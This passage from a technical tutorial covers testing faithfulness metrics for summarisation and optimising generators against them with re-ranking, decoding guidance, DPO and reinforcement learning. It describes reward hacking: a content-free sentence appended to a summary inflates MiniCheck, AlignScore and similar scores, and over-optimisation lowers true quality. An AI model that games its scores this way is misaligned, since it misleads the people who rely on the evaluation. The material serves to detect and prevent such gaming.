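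They also found that most scores were lower for broad statements than for specific ones in the legal and fiction summaries. The broad statements may have been less faithful, or they may only have been harder to verify because their support was scattered across the source. If the second explanation is right, optimisation would favour isolated details over sentences that sum up a long passage.

To apply the test, a developer can correct 50 or 100 faulty outputs by hand, produce several rewordings of each faulty output that keep its meaning, and count how often the corrected version scores above all the rewordings. The comparison matters most for best-of-n selection, because the candidates for one source often differ more in wording than in faithfulness. If the score responds mainly to wording, so will the selection.

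### Adding phrases without content

If adding a sentence with no information about the subject raises a score, a generator trained against that score can learn to add such sentences. Ramprasad and Wallace searched for them systematically. For each score, they took the top-scoring fifth of summaries and listed the word pairs that were unusually common there. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document, with slightly different wording for each score.

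They first submitted these phrases alone, in place of a summary. The phrases scored more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini and much smaller ones such as Mistral-7B. A fixed closing phrase could therefore outweigh a real difference in quality when summarisation systems are ranked by one of these scores.

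Ramprasad and Wallace also printed individual examples, which they chose because they were striking. The last column below is the plain average of the scores for the claim and the phrase.

| Score | Claim | Phrase alone | Claim followed by phrase | Average of claim and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
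| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

In the MiniCheck example, the model correctly scored the claim that water has a "structural memory" as almost unsupported. Averaging that score with the empty phrase's score accounts for the whole rise, so the claim's own score need not have changed. Averaging also accounts for the UniEval example. A developer can deal with this effect by looking at the lowest sentence score as well as the mean. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined score is well above the average, so the phrase seems to have had an effect beyond averaging.

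The phrases did not inflate QuestEval, but this is weak evidence in its favour because QuestEval didn't respond to corrections either. The prompted judge responded to corrections and barely responded to the phrases, as a faithfulness score should.

One objection is that no summariser writes such phrases, so the test uses inputs the scores were never meant to handle. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these scores as suitable for any source and summary. Their reply is even stronger when a score is used for optimisation, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not they resemble the texts on which researchers validated the score. A short phrase that scores well for every source is also easy for a model to learn. A developer whose score fails this test should expect stock phrases in the output, and can catch them by repeating the search for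 common word pairs during training.

### Searching for the text that the score rates highest

The tests so far check for weaknesses that someone already suspects. Searching for the highest-scoring text for a source can reveal others. If that text is a poor summary, optimisation can produce one too, so it is better to see it before optimising.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, describe a simple search that needs no training. It builds a summary out of the source's own sentences:

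1. Score every source sentence as if it were a complete summary, and keep the best one.
2. Add each remaining sentence in turn, score the result, and keep the addition that gives the highest score.
3. Repeat until the summary has the required number of sentences.

This is a greedy search. It never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it may miss the best combination. But choosing three sentences from an article of 30 takes only 87 scorings, compared with 4,060 for trying every combination.

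Deutsch and colleagues ran the search with QuestEval on the articles in SummEval and REALSumm (another collection of CNN/DailyMail summaries, with human judgements of 25 systems). The resulting extracts scored higher on QuestEval than the output of every system in either collection, but on REALSumm their ROUGE-2 scores were among the lowest.

The extracts consist entirely of source sentences, so nearly everything in them has support, and the low ROUGE-2 probably doesn't mean that they were unfaithful. They seem to lack the content that the references' writers chose. QuestEval's recall half is meant to detect missing content of this kind, so the result suggests that its questions were a poor guide to what matters in an article.

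A score that measures only faithfulness gives the search even less guidance. In the bridge story, SummaC would give each of the four source sentences a score close to 1, so the sentence about the plaque would score about as well as the one about the closure. A faithfulness score should produce this tie, so the developer needs another way to select for relevance.

A wrong translation can score higher than a correct one on Prism-src, a reference-free metric. Prism-src is the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to the output given the original. The German word *Kater* can mean a tomcat or a hangover. For a sentence about a man who was not ill but had a bad hangover, the highest-scoring translation that Deutsch and colleagues found said he had "one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6.

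An extractive search can't find tricks that use words from outside the source, so it makes sense to add the empty phrases from the previous test and some of the generator's own sentences to the pool of candidates. Someone should then read the highest-scoring texts for about 20 sources. If they are mostly dull extracts, training will probably push the generator towards writing dull extracts. If the texts contain filler, the score needs fixing before anyone uses it.

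### Scoring the human references

If a dataset has human-written references, a developer can score them and see where they rank among the systems. Deutsch and colleagues found that nearly every system in SummEval and REALSumm had a higher QuestEval score than the references. Prism-src had the same problem, and for German-to-English translation, only one system scored below the human translations.

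One proposed explanation for why QuestEval ranked human-written references low is that its question weighter learned from the same CNN/DailyMail data as the summarisation systems. The weighter and the systems may therefore have learned the same signals of a good summary, which people don't rely on when they write. COMET-QE, a translation score trained directly on human judgements of quality, ranked the references low less often, which fits this explanation.

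When a faithfulness score ranks reference summaries low, the fault may lie with the score or with the references. The references in CNN/DailyMail are not especially good summaries, and a good faithfulness score should rank XSum references low because most of them contain unsupported details. The test is more informative with human-written summaries that someone has checked against the source. If those still score below ordinary system output, optimisation will move the generator away from careful human writing. The low scores are most likely because people reword and combine source material more than the score can handle.

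### Are reference-free scores unfit to measure progress?

Deutsch and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion from their experiments that nobody should use a reference-free score to measure progress on summarisation or translation.

1. A reference-free score is a function M(x, y) of a source x and an output y.
2. A text generator also assigns a number to each possible output for a given source, and uses a search procedure to find an output with a high number.
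3. So a reference-free score becomes a generator as soon as someone adds a search:

> g(x) = the text y with the highest M(x, y)

4. No system can score higher on M than g. In this sense researchers already know the best system, and raising M further is only a matter of better searching.
5. Texts that resemble g(x) get high scores, and texts that differ from it get lower ones even if they are better.
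6. Therefore M is unfit to measure progress.

A reference-based score avoids the first premise because it also depends on a human-written text that the generator never sees.

The first three premises are correct, but they don't by themselves show that a score is unfit to measure progress. A person who rates a summary's faithfulness after reading the article and the summary is also using only the source and the output. The argument up to the fourth premise applies to that person, even to one who never makes a mistake, and nobody would conclude that an infallible rater can't measure progress. A score is unfit when the texts it rates highest are bad, and that depends on its errors. The argument therefore depends mainly on the fifth premise, which is an empirical claim.

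The fourth premise also understates how hard the search can be. The best text is easy to define but may be impractical to find, and a model may be better at judging texts than at writing them. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found this with a larger version of Prism-src. Its own translations ranked around the middle or lower for most of the languages examined, yet it could rank other systems about as well as BLEU, the standard measure of n-gram overlap with reference translations. Among 885 pairs of systems that human raters had clearly separated, it ordered 88% correctly, against 87% for BLEU. It also made more outright mistakes, ordering 61 pairs the wrong way round, against 37 for BLEU.

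#### Evidence that scores favour their own output

To support the fifth premise, Deutsch and colleagues treated the highest-scoring text from each search as a *pseudo-reference*, a stand-in for a human-written reference. They compared each system's output with it, using ordinary reference-based measures, and checked how closely the results tracked the original reference-free score. These are the correlations for QuestEval across systems:

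| Collection of summaries | Similarity measured by QAEval | Similarity measured by ROUGE-2 | Similarity measured by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| REALSumm | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The average of 0.88 suggests that scoring a system with QuestEval is almost the same as measuring its similarity to the extract that QuestEval scores highest. But QAEval is also based on generating and answering questions, so some of that agreement may come from the shared method. When BERTScore is the similarity measure, the average drops to 0.74. It drops further, to 0.49, when the pseudo-reference is the best of several BART summaries instead of an extract, and on SummEval alone it is 0.19. How strong the equivalence is for QuestEval therefore depends on how one measures similarity. It was stronger for the two translation scores, with average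 correlations above 0.9 using BERTScore.

A high correlation would also arise if QuestEval and the pseudo-reference both tracked real quality. Better systems would then resemble the pseudo-reference more closely and score higher without any favouritism. Favouritism would be clear if QuestEval ranked systems close to the pseudo-reference higher than people did.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a scoring model's bias towards translations like its own distorts its ranking of systems. For each language pair, they identified the systems whose translations were most and least similar to the model's own, and compared the model's ranking of these systems with that of human raters. The model sometimes ranked the most similar system too high and sometimes too low, and did the same with the least similar. Deutsch and colleagues accept that Agrawal and colleagues found no harm to the rankings,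 but maintain that their own correlations prove a bias exists.

The disagreement is smaller when a score is used for optimisation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that their model scored systems fairly because it differed from most of them. It had learned from many languages at once, and its translations were outliers. None of those systems had been optimised against it. Training a generator against a score removes that difference by design, so the finding that rankings were unharmed no longer applies to that generator.

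#### What the argument means for faithfulness

Deutsch and colleagues used ROUGE and other reference-based measures as a substitute for human judgement because collecting new ratings for all the systems would have cost too much, which they list as a limitation. The substitution is fairly reasonable for translation but poor for faithfulness, since ROUGE-1 barely correlated with the faithfulness ratings that Maynez and colleagues collected.

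They also concede that some qualities, including faithfulness and fluency, have no natural reference, and that including one would bring no obvious benefit. For these qualities they recommend using reference-free scores for diagnosis but not as targets. Their example is fluency. The probability that a language model assigns to a text is a useful statistic, but the system that scores highest on it is the language model itself. Similarly, a program that copies a sentence from the source would get the highest score for faithfulness, because its output is faithful, without being any advance in summarisation.

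This argument is compatible with optimising a faithfulness score, but not with treating the optimised score as the evidence of success. It applies more strongly to QuestEval, which is meant to measure relevance too, than to a score meant to measure faithfulness alone.

### Additional tests for prompted judges

GPT-4o-mini did better in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests than any specialised score, which makes a prompted judge an attractive optimisation target. But it can still be manipulated. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) examines attacks in which small changes to a text raise a judge's score. Prompted judges may also rely on their own knowledge instead of the source.

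A developer can test whether a judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the source by altering a well-known fact in the source and checking whether the judge picks a summary that matches the altered source or one that matches the real world. GPT-4o-mini seldom picked the wrong one when Ramprasad and Wallace tried this, but larger studies have since shown that the problem varies greatly between models.

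Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to grade answers to questions against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. The models were told to follow the reference even when it was wrong. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell by 49.3 points on the science questions, but that of a version that reasons before answering fell by only 13.8. Larger models were not reliably better, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the swapped reference.

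Newer models may still have this weakness, despite GPT-5's result. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told models to answer questions from a passage alone and to ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than when it agreed. They tested question answering rather than grading, but a faithfulness judge also has to read a whole passage, whereas the judges in the experiments by Lee and colleagues only had to match a short answer. Sun and colleagues warn that the same tendency biases models that act as judges.

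The choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) examines texts that models wrote from true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Its main judge, Kimi K3, rated the texts based on false facts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the difference was three to four times as large. The researchers had chosen Kimi K3 for its agreement with human annotators. Without that check, they might have reported a much stronger effect.

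Optimising against a judge that relies on its own knowledge can train a generator to add background facts. Some of those facts will be wrong, and the judge may lack the knowledge to detect errors about obscure subjects.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides a ready-made program for testing prompted judges. The program rewrites each text so that the correct verdict should change, and separately alters its layout, wording or length so that the verdict should stay the same. These checks are sensible, but passing them may be weak evidence that a judge detects unfaithful text well. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) ranked 11 judge models by how often they passed the harness's faithfulness tests, and compared this ranking with one based on human labels from FaithBench, a collection of summaries by recent language models. The rankings' correlation was only 0.100, because good and bad judges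 had similarly high pass rates.

Ludwick and Hsiao's own program, SANE, has a language model design the tests for each scoring criterion. The same edit can call for opposite results under different criteria, as when adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise one for coverage. The judges' pass rates on SANE's faithfulness tests had a rank correlation of 0.852 with the human-labelled ranking. This figure is uncertain because it comes from 11 models and one criterion, but the gap between the two programs is large.

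Automatically written tests need checking before use. When Ludwick and Hsiao had GPT-5.2 review the tests for all five criteria they studied, it found that about 57% of SANE's tests and about 61% of the harness's were valid. The rest had the wrong expected result or didn't make the intended change. A developer who skipped the review would mistake many faults in the tests for faults in the judge.

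## Choosing how to optimise and how far to push

Choosing among texts a generator has already written keeps the output close to what it would have written anyway. Changing the generator can make it produce texts it would almost never have written before, which leaves more room for both improvement and gaming.

### Re-ranking finished texts

Re-ranking, or best-of-n, means generating n candidates for a source, scoring each one and keeping the highest. An exact re-ranker computes the target score itself and needs no training, but every output requires n generations and n scorings. With QuestEval, scoring eight candidates for each of 1,000 articles takes almost six hours at the speed Laban and colleagues measured.

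Re-ranking limits how much the output distribution can differ from the original generator's. If the generator writes a particular summary with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability at most n × p, so best-of-8 makes no summary more than eight times as likely as before.

How the candidates are produced matters as much as how many there are. Beam search builds a text word by word, keeping the k most probable partial texts at each step, and ends with k finished candidates. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that wider beams contained candidates with higher faithfulness scores, but the model's top-ranked candidate improved only slightly. Random sampling gives more varied candidates, but they are worse on average. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect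 Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports an average AlignScore on XSum of 61.9 for BART's first beam-search summary and about 19 for its random samples. For the newer Llama 3.2, the figures were 86.1 and 67. Picking the best of several random samples may therefore do no better than beam search without re-ranking, so the fair baseline is the best ordinary decoding method.

A learned re-ranker, such as the one that Pernes and colleagues trained for CTC relevance, is a model trained to reproduce the order in which a target score ranks candidates. The developer scores a large set of candidates once to train the model, which can then rank each new candidate in one pass. This saves time if the target score is slow to compute. It also works for a score that needs a human reference, because only the training stage uses the reference. However, the re-ranker adds its own errors to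 those of the target score, so selection favours candidates that the re-ranker overrates, including some that the target score would have ranked too low to be selected.

### Guidance during decoding

A score can also steer the text while the generator is writing it. Wan and colleagues did this with a method called lookahead. For each possible next word, the program has the model finish the summary, scores the result for faithfulness, and adds that score to the model's own preference:

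> value of a word = log P(text up to and including the word | source) + w × highest faithfulness score among the completions

Lookahead has to complete each possible summary before scoring it, because faithfulness scores work poorly on fragments. The weight w sets how much the faithfulness score counts in choosing the next word. In one example, the model's most probable next word was "World", which led to an unfaithful summary, and lookahead made it choose "British" instead.

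Lookahead can find summaries that ordinary beam search would drop halfway through, but it takes a lot of computation. If the program tries five next words at each of 23 positions, it writes and scores 115 complete summaries for one article.

To avoid this slowdown, Wan and colleagues trained a new model on the guided summaries together with the human references. It wrote similarly faithful summaries by choosing the most probable word at each step, in as little as a sixth of the time. They then repeated the process, applying the faithfulness-aware methods to the new model to produce the next round of training data. After two rounds, the latest model outperformed the original guided one. Repetition pushes the optimisation further because each round starts from an already optimised model, but it also passes on any metric gaming in the guided summaries.

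### Preference training on scored pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. Ye and colleagues built such pairs from source documents alone. They had the model write two similarly worded summaries of each document, scored both with two metrics, and kept only the pairs on which the metrics agreed. Similar wording makes it more likely that a difference in score reflects a difference in facts.

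For a preferred text a and a rejected text b, the standard DPO loss is:

> loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b)) ] )

P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the starting model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the preferred text's probability, relative to the starting model, more than the rejected text's.

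With DPO, the developer scores the pairs once, before training, so even a slow metric is practical. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the original. DPO also ignores the size of the difference in scores, so a few extreme scores can't dominate the training. But a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, counts as much as a difference of 0.5.

DPO changes the probability of every text, including texts unlike those in the training pairs, so it can exaggerate whatever feature separates preferred texts from rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality rises and then falls under DPO and similar methods, as it does in training against a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove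 the over-optimisation.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeatedly scores new texts from the generator and uses the scores to update it. Many small updates can lead to texts the starting model would almost never have written.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over texts that the trained model writes, of log(P/P₀). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training then maximises:

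> average score − β × KL divergence

This β is the weight of the penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact solution:

> P(text) is proportional to P₀(text) × e^(score/β)

For a score between 0 and 1, no text therefore becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. This limit is 7.4 with β = 0.5, slightly below the limit of 8 for best-of-8, and about 22,000 with β = 0.1. The weight β is hard to interpret without knowing the score's range, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Real training only approximates this solution. Without a penalty, the length and settings of the training run are the main limits on how far the model moves.

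| Method | When the target score is computed | Extra work for each new text | Texts within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-ranking | For every candidate | n generations, n scorings | The n candidates |
| Learned re-ranking | Once, for training data | n generations, n passes through the re-ranker | The n candidates |
| Guidance during decoding | Many times per text | Many completions and scorings | Any path through words the search considers |
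| DPO | Once, for the pairs | None | Texts that share features with the preferred ones |
| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty | Throughout training | None | Rare texts, within a limit set by β |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Throughout training | None | Whatever training can find |

Re-ranking is a sensible first step even for a developer who intends to train the generator, because it leaves the model unchanged and gives results within hours. If human raters see no improvement from best-of-8, training much harder against the same score is unlikely to help.

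### How much selection improves quality

A simple model shows how much to expect. Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal among the candidates for one document, with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from the candidates' average. Then:

> quality = r × score + remainder

The remainder averages zero at every score. Because selection depends only on the score, the remainder also averages zero for the selected text, so that text's expected quality is r times its expected score. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the highest-scoring of eight texts raises the expected score by that amount and expected quality by 1.42r standard deviations.

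With r = 0.3, quality rises by 0.43. A perfect judge would raise it by 0.56 with only two candidates, and the score would need about 21 to match that. About a third of the time, the selected summary is worse than the average candidate.

Under these assumptions, the average quality of the selected summaries rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls, however many candidates there are.

A decline requires a different relation between score and quality. One possibility is that quality rises with the score at first but falls at high scores. In the last column of the table below, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of 0.3s − 0.1(s² − 1), which peaks at s = 1.5. The correlation between score and quality is still exactly 0.3.

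| Candidates | Rise in score | Rise in quality, straight relation | Rise in quality, bent relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The two cases are indistinguishable with two candidates, but with 1,000 the bent relation removes almost all of the gain. A correlation measured on ordinary output can't reveal this, because it is a poor guide to the few texts with extreme scores.

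When a metric's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error rather than high quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. In this model, optimisation does little harm if the errors are normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values.

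### Why a pooled correlation can mislead

The r in this calculation is the correlation among candidates for a single document. Published correlations are usually computed across summaries of many documents or from many systems, and they can differ greatly from r.

Suppose half of the variation in both score and quality comes from the documents, because some articles are easier to summarise than others. If the correlation is 0.8 between document averages and 0.2 among the candidates for each document, the pooled correlation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A developer who used the pooled correlation would expect best-of-8 to raise quality by 0.71 standard deviations. But re-ranking only chooses among candidates for the same document, so the relevant correlation is 0.2 and the actual gain is 0.28 standard deviations. These standard deviations are also smaller, because they measure only the variation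 within a document.

Pooling over systems has a similar effect. Even the correlation of 0.524 that Deng and colleagues found for individual summaries partly reflects differences between systems, whereas the candidates in a re-ranking pool normally come from one generator.

The pooled correlation can also underestimate r, for example when a checker gives low scores to all summaries of long articles but ranks the candidates for each article well.

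A developer can estimate r directly by having people rate several candidates for each document, subtracting the document's average score from each candidate's score and its average rating from each rating, and correlating the results. Disagreement between raters lowers the estimate, so several ratings per text are better than one.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. These four often occur together but need different remedies.

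*Regressional* effects arise because every inexact measure contains noise, and selecting for a high value also selects for favourable noise. Suppose eight summaries of an article are equally faithful, but QuestEval happens to generate easier questions for one of them. That summary is selected, and its score overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable. It produces the shortfall in the straight-line model, and a more accurate score reduces it.

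*Extremal* effects occur when optimisation produces texts for which the usual relation no longer holds. For example, once a summary consists entirely of copied sentences, selecting for longer copied passages adds no faithfulness and may crowd out the main news. The bent relation above is a simple model of this. Stopping optimisation earlier and retraining the checker on optimised texts both help.

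In *causal* effects, the optimiser changes the score without changing whatever made the score track the goal. For example, careful summarisers may make few mistakes and also tend to write "the article reports that". A checker trained on their work may then favour the phrase, and a generator can raise its score by adding it without making fewer mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with a teacher who alters students' grades. Stopping optimisation earlier does not help, because even the first added phrase brings no improvement.

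*Adversarial* effects require a second party with its own aims. For example, a publisher might pay suppliers of summaries by MiniCheck score, and a supplier could then end every summary with a sentence claiming that the document supports it. The publisher can make this harder by keeping the scoring method secret or changing it without notice. A generator trained against a score need not have aims of its own, so most of the gaming described so far is extremal or causal.

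### Measuring how far best-of-n moves the output

KL divergence also measures how far re-ranking moves the output. Let u be the share of the generator's possible texts that score below a given text. For a random text, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n × u^(n−1), because all the other candidates must score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected texts gives log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). That average is −1/n, so:

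> KL divergence of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It grows very slowly with n, which is why best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the generator rarely produces the same text twice among the n samples. That usually holds for sampled summaries of several sentences, but less often for very short answers. The formula doesn't apply to beam search, because beam candidates are not independent samples.

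### Gold reward curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. It labelled pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked the large model's score, the *gold* reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

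> Best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)
>
> Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. In both formulas, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance optimisation can cover before the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

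Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so KL divergence can't show which of two methods has optimised harder. The rise in the target score is a better common scale. When gold reward was plotted against it, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike.

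At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. In effect, it only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Simple noise can't explain the fall in gold reward, since the straight-line model predicts a steady rise. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects. Their gold reward came from a model that scored responses to general instructions, so the values of α and β don't carry over to faithfulness scores.

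### How common declines are

Outside language models, declines in the true reward are common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised proxy rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, and varied how closely the proxy matched the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

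One explanation for the decline in true reward is geometric. Each possible way of behaving is a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a wall of the solid, it has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The risk of such a drop grows as the optimiser continues, because it meets more walls.

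A length limit could have a similar effect on summaries. At first, a generator can raise its score by removing unsupported details, which is a real improvement. Once it has removed them all, the easiest way to raise the score further may be to copy sentences from the source instead of rewording them.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward declines, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it often stopped too soon, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% depending on the environment. The rule may not be worth using when a decline would do little harm.

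### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the score. A generator can behave like the starting model except that it very occasionally writes a text with an enormous, undeserved score. If such texts are not too rare under the starting model, making them slightly more common adds almost no KL divergence. The average score can then rise without limit while the divergence approaches zero and quality stays the same.

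If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

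Most faithfulness scores lie between 0 and 1, and a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. A developer loses this protection by training on a checker's raw output instead of the probability computed from it. Optimising a bounded score can still cause an ordinary decline, since even an empty phrase can score 0.98 on MiniCheck. The independence assumption is also doubtful for faithfulness scores, because their errors depend on features such as copying.

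### Over-optimisation without training

Re-ranking can also lower quality if n, the number of candidates, is large enough. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n eventually over-optimises an imperfect reward model, and they observed this on school mathematics problems. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high.

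Their analysis depends on the reward model's typical error ε and on coverage, which describes how readily the generator produces good texts. If one sample in 50 is good, the coverage coefficient C for always giving a good answer is 50. In the worst case, no selection method can come closer to that ideal than:

> ¼ × √(C × ε²)

For C = 50 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is about 0.18. Generating more candidates can't close it, but a better generator or a more accurate score can. Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious selection method that stops favouring higher scores beyond a chosen point. Its performance did not get worse as n grew.

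In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They conclude that quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. This holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, but a more irregular relation between score and quality can produce several turning points.

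One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the score. In one experiment, the score was misleading only for the top 5% of responses. With a well-chosen λ and around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n still achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

The safe amount of optimisation also depends on how much data went into the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law for reward models trained on M comparisons and optimised within a KL budget of K nats:

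> achievable gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a decline. More data helps only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The predicted shape fitted well, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. The law is only a rough guide for most faithfulness checkers, because they learn from labelled examples rather than comparisons.

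### Finding the right n

A developer can estimate the best n from one set of human ratings. For each of a sample of documents, the generator writes N candidates, the program ranks them by score from lowest (1) to highest (N), and people rate their quality without seeing the scores. If someone drew n of the N candidates at random, the candidate with rank i would be the highest-scoring one with probability:

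> C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality of best-of-n for every n up to N. With 16 candidates for each of 50 articles, the whole curve requires 800 ratings. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used the same kind of estimate to avoid drawing new samples for each n.

Fifty articles are enough to detect a substantial gain but not to locate the peak precisely. In the example with r = 0.3, the uncertainty in average quality is about 0.14 standard deviations. That is small compared with the gain of 0.43 from best-of-8, but larger than the further 0.10 from moving to best-of-16. If the ratings show no clear difference between two values of n, the smaller one takes less compute and keeps the output closer to the original generator.

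## Re-ranking summaries by QuestEval or CTC consistency

Re-ranking leaves the generator unchanged, so it shows what a score selects for without the complications of training. In 2022, Pernes and colleagues compared several target scores by using each to choose among candidate summaries from the same model, BART. Only the selection rule varied, so the experiment isolates the effect of each target score, though BART is much weaker than current language models.

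### Candidates, target scores and the learned re-ranker

The experiment used two public versions of BART, one for CNN/DailyMail and one for XSum. BART generated eight candidate summaries of each test article by beam search, and the baseline was the summary that beam search ranked first.

Two exact re-rankers used QuestEval and CTC consistency. Learned re-rankers were trained to approximate ROUGE-L, QuestEval, CTC relevance, or the sum of CTC relevance and CTC consistency. A learned re-ranker scored 1,000 summaries in 23 seconds, while QuestEval took 44 minutes, about 115 times as long. Pernes and colleagues did not train a re-ranker on CTC consistency alone, because computing CTC consistency directly takes less than twice as long as running a learned re-ranker.

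The learned re-ranker is a version of BERT, a small pretrained language model. It reads an article and a candidate and returns a number called the energy, E. Low energy means a good summary. For training, BART wrote up to eight candidates per article, and the target score put them in order. The ListMLE loss measures how probable this order is under the re-ranker, filling one place at a time:

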